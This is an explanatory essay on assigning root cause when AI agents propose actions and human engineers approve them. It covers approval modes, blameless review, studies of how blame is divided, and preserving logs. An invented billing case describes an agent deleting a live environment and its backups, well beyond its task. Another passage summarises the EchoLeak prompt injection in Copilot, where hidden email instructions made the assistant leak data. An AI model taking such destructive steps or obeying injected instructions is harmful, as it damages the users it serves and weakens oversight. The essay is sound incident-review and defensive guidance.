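# Assigning root cause in incidents involving both human operators and AI agents

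## Incidents in which an AI agent acts and a human approves

When an organisation reviews an incident, it assigns root cause by deciding which of the incident's causes to record as the one to fix. Airlines, hospitals and software companies have long done this for failures involving people, machines and the organisations that put the two together. A less familiar case is one in which an AI agent chooses an action, asks a person for permission, and carries it out once the person agrees. If the action does damage, the company can record the root cause as the agent's choice, the person's approval, or the conditions the company set up for both. That decision largely determines what the company changes afterwards.

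### How an agent acts

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools, such as a command line or a browser. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) stresses that agents do this autonomously. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, refers to "limited human supervision". The amount of supervision varies a great deal, and much of what follows depends on it.

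Many current agents are built around a language model, which only produces text. Ordinary code around the model, called scaffolding, turns that text into action. When the user types a request, the scaffolding sends it to the model along with the developer's instructions and a description of the available tools. The model then writes either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the input to give it, such as a command to list the jobs running on a server. The scaffolding runs the command and feeds the output back to the model, which writes its next call. This loop can repeat many times in one task. Some agents find and reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software and data.

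The approval prompt, the message in which an agent asks permission for a specific action, appears after the model has chosen the action and made the tool call, but before the call is executed. The person sees whatever the scaffolding, the code around the model, displays, which might be the full command or a summary. "The AI did it" can therefore mean that the model chose badly, or that the scaffolding showed too little to the person or to the model. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding does not pass on all the error messages.

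A tool call also needs credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that a system checks before it accepts a command. These are often the operator's own. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes a common set-up in which people run an agent on their own computer under their own account. This is convenient, but it lets the agent impersonate the user and do anything the user's account allows. It also weakens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who took an action so that they cannot later deny it. Google forbids this set-up for agents that touch its live systems. According to *AI in SRE*, an account by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues of how Google's reliability engineers use AI, each agent must have an identity separate from any person's and receive permissions only when it needs them.

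An agent's use of a person's account can affect the causes of an incident as well as the records of it. People accumulate access rights that they never use and may not know they have. A right to delete a database does little harm while its holder has no reason to use it, but an agent that tries several routes to its goal may well come across it. Ezell and colleagues count excessive tool access among the conditions that can cause an incident, and cite a 2024 case in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer and the agent's changes left the machine unusable.

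### Four arrangements of control

Researchers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for operating undersea equipment remotely. An incident review needs to distinguish only four ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the action | Who authorises it | Who carries it out |
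|---|---|---|---|
| The AI advises and a person acts | The person, with the AI's suggestion to hand | The person | The person |
| The AI proposes and a person approves each action | The agent | The person, one action at a time | The agent |
| A person grants standing permission | The agent | The person, in advance, for a whole class of actions | The agent |
| A person only monitors | The agent | Nobody at the time; the organisation did so in general terms when it deployed the agent | The agent, until the person stops it |

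Incidents in which a human approves each action are hard to review because the AI agent chooses the action but the human authorizes it. When the AI only advises, a person has to type the command and may notice what it does while typing. Under standing permission, nobody looks at the particular action, so the review has to examine the earlier decision to grant the permission. When each action needs approval, the agent chooses the specific action and a human then approves it, minutes or seconds before the damage.

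Real systems can switch between needing human approval and acting without it. Google's AI Operator, an agent that responds to alerts from live services, needs an engineer's approval for critical operations but handles minor incidents on its own. If a separate safety layer detects an elevated risk in the middle of a task, it sends the action to a person. A reviewer therefore can't tell who had control just from knowing which product was running, and has to establish whether the harmful action needed approval when it ran.

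These differences can be subtle, as in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent in manual mode stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. A keystroke switches the session to "accept edits" mode, a standing permission that, despite its name, also covers deleting files in the folders the user has opened to the agent. A user could easily grant permission to delete files without realising it.

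Standing permission is also very common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic published these figures to argue for a replacement, but they are counts of users' settings and seem hard to slant. Even if a company's policy requires approval of every action, many of its engineers may have settings that let some actions run without it.

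The replacement is "auto mode", now the usual starting mode, in which a second model checks actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the table's terms, auto mode is a standing permission with a machine checking individual actions, so no human would have approved the specific action that led to an incident. Anthropic still recommends that people themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Human approval therefore remains for the changes that can cause the worst outages.

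The terms for these roles can confuse reviewers because sources define them differently. Here, an approver is the person who authorises an action that an agent proposes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) uses "approver" for a user whom the agent involves only when it gets stuck, reaches a risky state or meets an action that needs consent. That role falls somewhere between approving each action and granting standing permission. "Consultant" is even more confusing because one scale in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of autonomy scales, uses it for the AI and another uses it for the user.

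### What a review records

Here, an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or loss of service. Official definitions differ on whether harm must have occurred. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the OECD's definition and the EU AI Act's "serious incident" both require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also accepts events that nearly caused harm. California's SB 53 counts certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer as incidents, whether or not harm follows.

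A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a live database, a person approves, and the command fails because the account lacks permission. The agent's choice and the person's approval are the same as they would have been if the deletion had succeeded, so a company can learn almost as much from a near miss as from an incident, without the harm.

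Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter from the company's book on running large systems, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the response, the root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions meant to prevent a repeat. Google's postmortems are blameless, meaning that reviewers ask why an action made sense to the person at the time and do not punish honest mistakes.

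"Root cause" is hard to define. Google has senior engineers check whether the root cause in a draft is "sufficiently deep", but the chapter describing this check gives no rule for when to stop digging. Such a rule is hardly possible, because every cause has causes of its own. If an engineer approved a bad command because the prompt was unclear, someone designed the prompt, and someone else decided not to test it. It is more accurate to define the root cause as the one reviewers choose to fix or report, a choice that depends partly on the purpose of the review.

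A contributing factor is any other condition without which the incident would have been less likely or less severe. This definition follows the wording of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. ICAO separately defines "causes" as whatever led to the accident, but the international pilots' federation IFALPA wants that word removed. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023) argues that the paragraph headed "causes" is often the only part of an accident report that journalists read, and that calling an error a cause gives it too much weight and always implies blame. Investigators in Australia, Brazil and several other countries already omit the word.

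IFALPA's point is reasonable, and it probably applies to software too. But a list of nine contributing factors doesn't show a company with one engineering team which one to address first. Someone still has to choose, and dropping the term only makes that choice less visible.

### Three questions that reviews confuse

Much of the trouble over the word "cause" comes from asking at once why an incident happened, who is accountable for it, and who pays for it.

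The causes of an incident are the conditions that, if changed, would make a repeat less likely. There are usually several, and none of them has to be a person. Who must answer for the incident depends on duties. The people or offices that had authority over what went wrong owe an explanation and a repair, and they can include a manager who was asleep at the time. Who pays depends on contracts, insurance and law. A company may owe its customers a refund under their contract even if its own review finds that nobody acted unreasonably.

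An AI agent can be part of the explanation for an incident, but nobody can discipline it or make it pay for the damage. If reviewers start by asking why the incident happened and drift into asking who must answer for it, they exclude the agent, and the approver is the nearest person left. Record-keeping can encourage this shift. Booth and colleagues ask industry, among other questions, how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation. That link is useful for accountability, but it establishes only that somebody approved the action, not what they saw, what they knew or what the agent had left out.

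A company can also use an accurate account of what happened to avoid the question of who was responsible. A record that says "the AI deleted the data" may be true, but people decided to deploy the agent and gave it access.

ICAO warns in its definitions that identifying a cause does not imply fault or liability. IFALPA complains, in effect, that readers ignore this warning, and readers inside a company are probably not much better. The three questions are related. The person who had the authority to remove a dangerous access right is also the person who can remove it now, and anyone who expects a finding to harm them has a reason to influence it. Still, recording the answers separately makes that influence easier to spot.

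### The billing example

The following case is invented.

A company's billing job gets stuck, and an engineer asks an AI agent to clear it. The agent uses the engineer's role, the set of access rights attached to the engineer's account, and needs approval for each action. The company's runbook, its written instructions for operating the billing system, omits the fact that the backups are in the same environment as the system they are meant to protect. An environment is the servers, storage and settings on which a service runs.

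The agent proposes, in a one-line summary, to recreate the environment, which means deleting it and building it again. The engineer approves in six seconds. It is the engineer's 41st approval of the day, a plausible number given that Anthropic describes prompts that call for dozens or hundreds of security decisions daily. The engineer's role includes permission to delete live production systems, but the engineer does not know this. The command deletes the environment and its backups, and billing is down for five hours.

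Everyone in the company accepts these facts but would still disagree about the root cause, as happened in public over Amazon's coding tool Kiro. Each answer below names something that meets the definition of a contributing factor, so we can't use the definition to choose between them.

- The engineer's manager would name the approval. The prompt existed so that a person would stop and think, and six seconds is very little time to think about a live system.
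- The engineer would name the summary, since one line about recreating an environment gave no warning about the backups. A minute spent staring at the same line might not have helped.
- The head of security would name the delete rights, and would add that the agent should never have been working through a person's role. Without those rights the command would have failed and the company would have had a near miss.
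- The team that looks after the agent might name the agent's choice of action, which was far larger than the task. The agent's supplier would probably reply that the agent asked first and that the customer had given it the access.
- The author of the runbook, if honest, would name the missing sentence about the backups.
- The infrastructure team would name the location of the backups. This did not make the deletion any more likely, but it made the deletion much more damaging.
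- Someone from Google's reliability group might ask why there was no dry run, a rehearsal that predicts what a command will do before it changes anything. Papapanagiotou and colleagues make this mandatory for any system that agents use.
- The operations director might name the 41 approvals. The company had made one person's attention its main safeguard and then used up that attention on routine requests.

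## Setting up a blameless review when an AI took part

Most of the people in the billing example have something to lose from the review, and together they hold most of the information it needs. Only the engineer knows how they interpreted the one-line summary, and the team that set up the agent probably knows why it was using a person's access rights. Anyone who expects the finding to hurt them has a reason to say as little as possible. Blameless review, which long predates AI agents, is a method for getting such people to talk.

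### Where the method came from

Blameless review began in medicine and aviation, and software companies borrowed it. Its best-known statement in software is an essay that John Allspaw wrote in 2012 for the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace, and reposted on Kitchen Soap (2013). Allspaw describes a cycle in which a company punishes an engineer for contributing to an outage, and other engineers stop volunteering details. Managers then know less about how people really do the work, so weaknesses stay hidden and the next outage becomes more likely.

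Etsy let engineers describe in full, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected and what they assumed. Allspaw borrows the terms "first story" and "second story" from the book *Behind Human Error*. A first story ends with somebody's mistake, while for a second story reviewers treat the mistake as a result of weaknesses in the organisation and look for those weaknesses.

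Google's teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem. Common triggers are any data loss and downtime above a set threshold, and anyone with a stake in an event can ask for a review. Google also rewards candour publicly. One engineer, whose release had taken down a critical service for four minutes, described the incident at a company-wide meeting and received two bonuses from colleagues for rolling back the release so quickly. Google credits its postmortems with reducing outages but gives no figures, and a company that spends so much on reliability would probably have improved anyway.

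"Blameless" can sound like a promise that nothing anyone does will ever have consequences. Hospitals faced this problem early, and their answer was "just culture", which protects honest error but not every kind of conduct. Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a guide for hospital executives, distinguishes four kinds of conduct:

- Human error is inadvertently doing something other than what one should have done.
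- Negligence is failing to recognise a risk that one should have recognised.
- Recklessness is consciously disregarding a visible and significant risk.
- An intentional rule violation is knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not one sees any danger in doing so.

Later versions, such as the one Patient Safety Solutions describes, reduce these to human error, at-risk behaviour and reckless behaviour. At-risk behaviour is a habit whose danger the person either no longer notices or believes to be justified. *'Just culture' model called better, allows discipline for reckless behavior* sets out the usual rule for hospital risk managers, which is to correct mistakes and bad habits without punishment and to discipline recklessness.

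One of Marx's cases shows why the line matters to an investigator. A hospital worker draws blood from a patient who is annoyed by the bright lights. The rules require the tubes to be labelled at the bedside, but the worker turns off the lights and labels them at the nurses' station, where a nurse has just put down another patient's unlabelled tube. The worker labels that one too, and the patient later reacts badly to a transfusion. Although the worker knowingly broke a rule, Marx does not class the act as reckless, because the worker saw no serious risk in it. He then asks whether the worker would have told the same story if breaking a rule meant discipline. The worker might instead have claimed to have followed the procedure and to have no idea how the mix-up happened.

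Somebody has to decide whether an action was acceptable. Allspaw argues that managers can't do this alone, because only people who do the work know what counts as normal. This matters even more with AI agents, since few companies have had time to learn what normal approval looks like.

### Evidence that fear of blame reduces reporting

Marx cites the Harvard physician Lucian Leape, who told the US Congress that hospital reporting systems captured only 2 to 3% of major errors. The low figure doesn't show that fear was the reason. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) provides better evidence from a study of drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. Trained investigators looked for errors over six months by reading charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately rated their unit and its nurse manager in a survey,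 which 159 of 289 people returned.

Edmondson found higher rates of detected errors in better-led units, though she had expected those units to make fewer errors. Across the eight units, the rank correlation between detected error rates and ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and that ranking largely matched the ranking by error rate. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient described feeling "on trial".

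Good managers probably don't cause drug errors, so their staff likely hid fewer of them. To support this, Edmondson split the errors by how they came to light. Errors known only from voluntary reports correlated with coaching at 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in the charts, the correlation was only 0.31, too weak to distinguish from chance.

Still, eight units is a very small sample. Edmondson also concedes that the study could not separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected. The survey item closest to fear of blame, on whether staff held mistakes against each other, correlated with error rates at only 0.44, which was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence that openness affects what an organisation hears about, and weaker evidence that fear of punishment is the main reason. A company that ranks its teams by the number of AI incidents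 they report may therefore end up punishing the most honest team.

Later researchers have mostly asked people what they fear. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that nurses worried about discipline, demotion, job loss and legal action when they reported incidents. These fears have some basis. The nurse RaDonda Vaught promptly reported a fatal medication error, as hospital rules required. According to *This is an absolute witch-hunt for nursing, and nobody feels safe*, the hospital fired her eight days later, and in 2022 a court convicted her of criminally negligent homicide.

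Announcing a just culture doesn't seem to be enough to remove the fear of blame. Edwards (2018), in *An assessment of the impact of just culture on quality and safety*, surveyed US hospitals and compared their answers with national data on safety culture. HealthExec's *‘Just Culture’ has failed to eliminate ‘culture of blame’ in hospitals* reports that 211 of the 270 hospitals that responded had adopted the model, and more than half thought it had helped. Yet Edwards found no improvement in how punitively staff thought their hospitals responded to error. The hospitals may have adopted the policy without changing what managers did, or the policy may not work very well. Either way, a company shouldn't assume that labeling a review "blameless" will make engineers feel safe.

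### What changes when an AI took part

A blameless review doesn't need to protect the AI agent, because calling its choice of action terrible won't discourage it from reporting its next mistake. Google's rule of assuming that everyone did the right thing with the information they had is a courtesy to people. Nobody needs to extend it to software, whose behaviour the company can test.

Some of the people responsible for the software have more to lose than the engineer who gave the approval. The team that deployed the agent chose its access rights and decided what the approval prompt would show. The agent's vendor wants to keep the customer and avoid liability. Managers who required staff to use the agent, or promised savings from it, would be embarrassed by a finding that the requirement contributed to an outage. All of them have a stake in what the review finds, and most outrank the engineer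 or have better legal support.

A review can fail by stopping at the person who approved the AI's output. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a nurse whose job is now to check a medical chatbot. The chatbot recommends a medicine that could harm the patient, and the nurse is blamed for not noticing. The paper applies Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs responsibility for a larger system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. A company whose review stops at the approver usually retrains them. Dekker and Laursen followed an organisation with 400 front-line operators that had long answered incidents with reprimands and extra training. The same incident often happened again with a different operator, because working conditions had not changed.

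A review can also fail by blaming "the model" and stopping there. This finding feels blameless because it names no person, and everyone may agree to it. The engineer is relieved, the deploying team keeps its configuration, the managers keep their policy, and the vendor is probably not in the room. But a customer usually can't retrain a vendor's model, so the only follow-up is to wait for a better version or tell everyone to be careful. In the billing example, the delete rights would remain and the backups would stay in the same place.

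### How people divide blame between a human and a machine

Experiments suggest that reviewers without guidance may put too much blame on the human when both the human and the AI make mistakes. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described fatal crashes to participants. Each car had a primary driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants mainly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When the primary driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

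The billing example has the same structure, with the agent as the primary driver and the engineer as the second. In one comparison, a machine that drove into a pedestrian received 68 points of blame out of 100 when its backup was a machine and 57 when its backup was a human, although it had done exactly the same thing in both cases. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version, reports that participants rated human and machine as equally competent.

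The human received more blame than the machine in all five studies, but the size of the gap varied widely. It was about 17 points in each of the first two studies and only about 3 points in the last and largest, which had 2,000 participants. A gap of 3 points would hardly matter in a real review.

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found a similar pattern in office work. Across four studies, they told 1,801 people about a two-member team that had mishandled bank loans, without saying which member was at fault. Participants gave the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined themselves as the human. Participants saw the AI as having less freedom to act, which explained part of the effect. The researchers did not preregister the studies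 (publish their analysis plan in advance), but the effect appeared in all four.

An approval prompt may make this worse. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people assign more blame to a human who could in theory have taken control, even if there was no time to do so. An engineer who could have clicked "reject" is in much the same position.

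Other experiments point the other way. In a scenario from Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides to hack bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 out of 100 and the user's at 42. When the user had also told the AI to do the hacking, the user scored 82 and the AI 62. In both cases, participants gave the higher rating to whichever one had chosen the harmful method. Meier, Wylie and Laham's *Who's to Blame?* found no difference between human and machine in two studies in which they acted independently. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm.

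These results are compatible if people blame whoever seems to have been in charge of the harmful step. In the billing example, it is unclear who was in charge, because the agent chose to recreate the environment and the engineer then agreed. Reviewers would probably assign blame differently depending on whether they read "the engineer approved the deletion of a live system" or "the agent deleted a live system", though both are true. The document that opens the review should therefore state both acts in the same sentence.

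Carro and Lagnado also found that mentioning the AI's developer reduced the causal role participants assigned to the user, but not the role they assigned to the AI. Who is invited to a review may therefore affect its result before anyone presents evidence.

The person who approved an AI agent's action may feel less responsible for it than colleagues expect. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each emergency, a support system left them six, four, two or only one action to choose from, and they could also refuse. Those with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did, and they refused in only 22 of 700 decisions. An approval prompt offers much the same choice, so an engineer might sincerely feel that there was little to decide. Colleagues who hear the story may think there was a great deal to decide, and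 could easily mistake the engineer's account for evasion.

All of this evidence comes from strangers judging invented cases or playing a simulation, usually online. Engineers reviewing a colleague's work know more and have to keep working together. None of the scenarios in Awad, Nyilasy or Carro and Lagnado includes a person approving a specific action that an agent proposed. The experiments are a good reason to guard against both errors, but they can't show which one a company's reviewers will make.

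### Who takes part and what they declare

The chair should be someone who did not choose, deploy or require the agent and who manages neither the engineer nor the team responsible for the agent. If a small company has no engineer who fits, a sensible person from another department, helped by a technical colleague, would be a better chair than the head of the deploying team. Experts will be at the meeting anyway to supply technical knowledge, but they can't easily make up for a chair who lacks independence.

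Everyone else can have an interest as long as they declare it at the start. For the billing example, the list might look like this.

| Participant | Interest to declare | Part in the review |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer who approved | Job and reputation | Gives the first account and helps choose the fixes |
| Another engineer who uses the same agent | May approve requests in the same way | Describes what an ordinary day of approvals is like |
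| The team that deployed the agent | Set its access and the prompt's display | Explains those choices |
| The infrastructure team and the runbook's author | Placed the backups; left out their location | Explain what they knew and whom they told |
| Any manager who required or promoted the agent | Targets or promised savings | Gives evidence but does not edit the finding |
| The agent's vendor | Sales and liability | Answers written questions but is absent when reviewers agree the finding |

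The second engineer is easy to forget but may be the most useful person in the review. If they also approve one-line summaries in a few seconds, the company learns that the first engineer's approval was normal behaviour and that replacing that engineer would achieve very little.

### Promising that admitting AI use carries no penalty

Because the agent used the engineer's role, system records may attribute the deletion to the engineer. In a less open company, the engineer could simply not mention the agent, as employees sometimes do. Before the first interview, someone with the power to discipline should make a written promise that removes the need to hide the agent's involvement.

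It could read, "Nobody will be penalised for using an AI tool in this work, approving what it proposed, or telling us about it." The promise should also cover tools the company hasn't authorised, because the people who used them have the strongest reason to stay silent. As in Marx's blood tube example, breaking a rule is not in itself reckless.

The promise should also state its limits. It shouldn't protect someone who saw a serious danger and ignored it, or who destroys records after the incident. A company also can't promise what a regulator or prosecutor will do, as the Vaught case shows, and an engineer who discovers this later will not trust the next promise. If managers suspect recklessness, a different group should investigate it without using what people told the reviewers.

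### Questions for the approver

The chair should hear the engineer's account before the group discusses causes, because knowing how the story ends makes the warning signs look more obvious than they were. Allspaw's list of actions, observations, expectations and assumptions adapts easily to an approval:

- What did you ask the agent to do, and how did you expect it to go about it?
- What was on the screen when you approved, and could you have opened more detail?
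- What did you take "recreate the environment" to mean?
- What did you believe the agent was able to delete?
- What were the 40 approvals before this one like?
- What would have made you refuse, and what would have happened to your work if you had?
- When did you realise something was wrong, and what did you do next?

The chair should avoid asking "Why didn't you check?" That implies the engineer should have checked, but usually nothing had seemed to need checking. It is better to ask what the engineer understood at the time, because the answer can show who else to question. If the engineer thought that "recreate" meant something like "restart", the chair should next question whoever designed the summary. If the engineer didn't know that the role could delete live systems, the chair should ask who granted that right and whether anyone ever reviewed it.

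In the example, the engineer was not reckless, because recklessness requires seeing a risk, and the engineer knew about neither the delete rights nor the location of the backups. Approving in six seconds might be an honest error or a risky habit, but just culture does not call for punishing either. The same test applies to people higher up. A manager who ignored a warning that the agent could delete live systems would be much closer to recklessness than the engineer.

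### Does blamelessness remove accountability?

Critics of blameless review argue that people take more care when they are penalized for mistakes, and some experiments support this. In *Effects of monetary reward and punishment on information checking behaviour*, two groups of 90 students performed a data-entry task. Those fined for errors made fewer of them, and checked more often and for longer, than those who faced no consequences. *The effect of punishment and feedback on correcting erroneous behavior* reports a similar result for 60 people on a simulated flying task, where punishment alone worked better than feedback or a combination of the two.

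These findings are credible, but they carry over poorly to incident reviews. The researchers could measure errors directly, whereas a company often learns what an approver saw and thought only if the approver explains it. Rewards also worked about as well as punishment in the data-entry experiments, so a company that wants more careful checking can reward it without frightening anyone. And more checking helps only if the approver has enough information to check, and the one-line summary provided very little.

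Allspaw replies that engineers remain accountable because they have to explain what happened and help prevent a repeat. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". This is a fair answer for the engineer, since having to describe one's own mistake in detail to a room of colleagues is a way of being held accountable.

The objection is stronger when it concerns the people who deployed the agent or required its use. A review that attributes everything to "the system" can hide that people designed that system and had the authority to change it. Blameless reviewers can still record that the head of a team approved the agent's access on a certain date, and what that person knew at the time. They can also give each fix a named owner and a deadline, including managers' fixes. If the owner of the access rights then leaves them in place for another six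 months, that is a new decision made with full knowledge of the risk, and the original promise of protection doesn't cover it.

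## Preserving the record of who did what

A promise not to punish may get the engineer to talk, but memory isn't enough to establish exactly what the approval prompt displayed or which permissions the agent had during the incident. Investigators can establish both from records if someone saves them in time.

People destroy a lot of evidence while trying to help. While billing is down, the security team will want to revoke the agent's delete rights, the runbook's author may add the sentence that was missing from it, and somebody will probably restart the agent to ask it what happened. These steps are sensible, but afterwards nobody can see the conditions under which the agent acted. The company should assign one person who isn't working on the recovery to save evidence. The team that deployed the agent may have to export the logs because nobody else has access, but the copy should be stored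 where that team can't edit it.

### What to save first

1. Pause the agent without closing its session, and copy whatever the session contains. Some agents work in containers, temporary computing environments that the vendor hosts, and OpenAI deletes a container's data when the container expires. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a feature called message threads, whose contents disappear within an hour of their last use.
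2. Freeze the logs. Switch off automatic deletion in the company's own systems, export the agent's activity log, and ask the vendor in writing to preserve its copy. Include the session or conversation identifier, which the vendor can use to find the right records.
3. Record the exact model version and its settings, such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. Use the dated version name if there is one, because a shorter name may point to a newer model next month.
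4. Save the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the outputs that tools returned to the agent, and a full list of what the agent's account could do. Do this before anyone revokes a right, and save the runbook before anyone corrects it.
5. Capture the approval prompt as the engineer saw it. If nobody took a screenshot and the software didn't log the display, feed the same proposed action to the same version of the software in a test environment and photograph the result.

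The last step also needs two timestamps, one for when the prompt appeared and one for when the engineer answered. Without both, nobody could know that the approval in the billing example took six seconds. Even then, the engineer may have spent part of those six seconds looking at something else.

Some agents also change between the incident and the review. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng et al., 2026) surveys agents that update their memory, skills and workflow rules from experience. If the billing agent stored a note warning against recreating environments after the outage, anyone who reran it a week later would be testing a different agent. A copy of these notes belongs with the logs, ideally made before anyone tells the agent that something went wrong.

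### What each record can show

Ezell and colleagues sort the evidence into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. The last column below is a guess at who would hold each item when a company buys its agent from a vendor.

| Evidence | What it can show | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Activity logs** | | |
| User and system prompts | What people told the agent to do | The company; the vendor for its own instructions |
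| Web pages, files and tool outputs | What the agent had in front of it, including any malicious instructions | The company, if it logged them |
| Scaffolding logs | What the surrounding code passed on, shortened or blocked | Whoever runs the scaffolding |
| Reasoning traces | The steps the model wrote down before acting | The vendor; the company may get only a summary |
| Actions and timestamps | What the agent did, and in what order | The company and often the vendor |
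| **System documentation and access** | | |
| Change logs | Whether a recent update might have changed the agent's behaviour | The vendor; the deploying team for its own changes |
| Version, settings and access to the model | What reviewers need to run the agent again | Both |
| **Tool information** | | |
| Permissions, and how the agent got them | What the agent could have done | The company's security team |
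| The tool's state before and after | What the action changed | The team that runs the tool |
| Errors and documentation | Whether the tool failed, or its instructions misled | The tool's supplier and the company |

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping a separate log for each component of an agent, including any second model that checks the first. Suppose the billing agent's model wrote a full description of the command, and the scaffolding cut it to one line before showing it to the engineer. A reviewer who had only the model's output would think that the engineer ignored a clear warning, while one who had only the text on the screen would think that the model never gave one.

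EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates how little outsiders can learn without these records. An attacker could hide instructions in an email and get Copilot to reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues could tell that Copilot's scaffolding had failed to filter the email, but not whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. The two failures might need different fixes.

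Even a complete activity log can omit information that reviewers need. If an agent works in a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which won't show whether the agent or the user agreed to a website's data policy in an earlier session. In the billing example, the activity log would include the command but not show that the backups were in the same environment. Reviewers would need the infrastructure team's configuration from before the deletion, and the deletion may have destroyed the most convenient copy.

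### How long vendors keep their copies

Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default when Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025. Terms now vary by model and feature, so a reviewer should look them up on the day of the incident. Several depend on whether the customer has a zero-retention contract, under which the vendor doesn't store prompts or responses after answering a request. The main terms in November 2026 were as follows.

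| Service | Normal retention | With a zero-retention contract |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Responses API, the interface through which a company's software calls its models | Responses for at least 30 days, unless the customer turns storage off; abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days | Neither, with narrow exceptions |
| OpenAI's hosted agents and conversations | Until the customer deletes them | The contract doesn't cover them |
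| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, versions 5 to 5.2 | 30 days | 30 days, unless Anthropic authorises an exception |
| Anthropic's Managed Agents | Until the customer deletes them | The contract doesn't cover them, unless the customer hosts them |
| Claude Code sessions on engineers' own computers, through Anthropic's Compliance API | 6 years, unless the customer sets another period | Not captured |

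Retention is less clear for Anthropic's other models. The company's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a 30-day deadline for deleting API inputs and outputs, while its developer page, *API and data retention*, describes conversation content as not retained by default. Both can be true because 30 days is a maximum, but a reviewer who reads only the first page might wait three weeks and then find nothing. It is safer to assume that the vendor has no copy until it confirms otherwise.

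Vendors also don't set these periods to suit customers' incident reviews. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the 30-day rule, in force since June 2026, as a way to detect misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI, which is testing a way to detect such misuse without keeping customers' data. Customers can't count on either company to hand over its safety logs after an outage.

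Under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the models that screen for misuse. It may also keep the text of a flagged session for up to two years. This probably wouldn't help in the billing example, because an engineer asking an agent to fix a stuck job doesn't look like misuse.

Other companies may also hold part of the record. If a customer reaches Anthropic's most capable models through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained data stays with the cloud provider, so the preservation request has to go to that provider. Outside tool servers have their own retention policies.

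The best protection is for the company to keep its own log, which a zero-retention contract doesn't prevent. Anthropic offers, in beta, a way to export records of an agent's activity to a service the customer chooses. The company should keep these records for longer than it takes to notice its slowest-emerging incidents. Thirty days is plenty for an outage that triggers alarms within minutes, but not for an agent that corrupts invoices until an accountant spots the problem at the end of the quarter. Complete logs contain customers' personal data, so keeping them creates a privacy risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that investigators can extend, with longer storage where agents handle riskier tasks.

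### When the audit log shows the wrong actor

An audit log records which account did what in a system. In the billing example, an entry that names the engineer would identify the correct account, but most readers would conclude that the engineer typed the command. The simplified entries below show what a log might contain with and without a separate identity for the agent.

| Field | Agent uses the engineer's account | Agent has its own identity |
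|---|---|---|
| Time | 14:16:27 | 14:16:27 |
| Account | engineer | billing-agent |
| Acting for | No such field | engineer |
| Action | Delete environment | Delete environment |
| Target | Live billing system | Live billing system |
| Approval | No such field | engineer, 14:16:26 |
| Agent session | No such field | Link to the activity log |

Google requires agents to have their own identities. Papapanagiotou and colleagues justify this rule mainly by the damage that one bad prompt could do with a developer's standing access, but the rule also makes the audit log much easier to interpret. A separate account isn't quite enough, because if the log shows only that "billing-agent" deleted the environment, reviewers can't tell who asked for the work.

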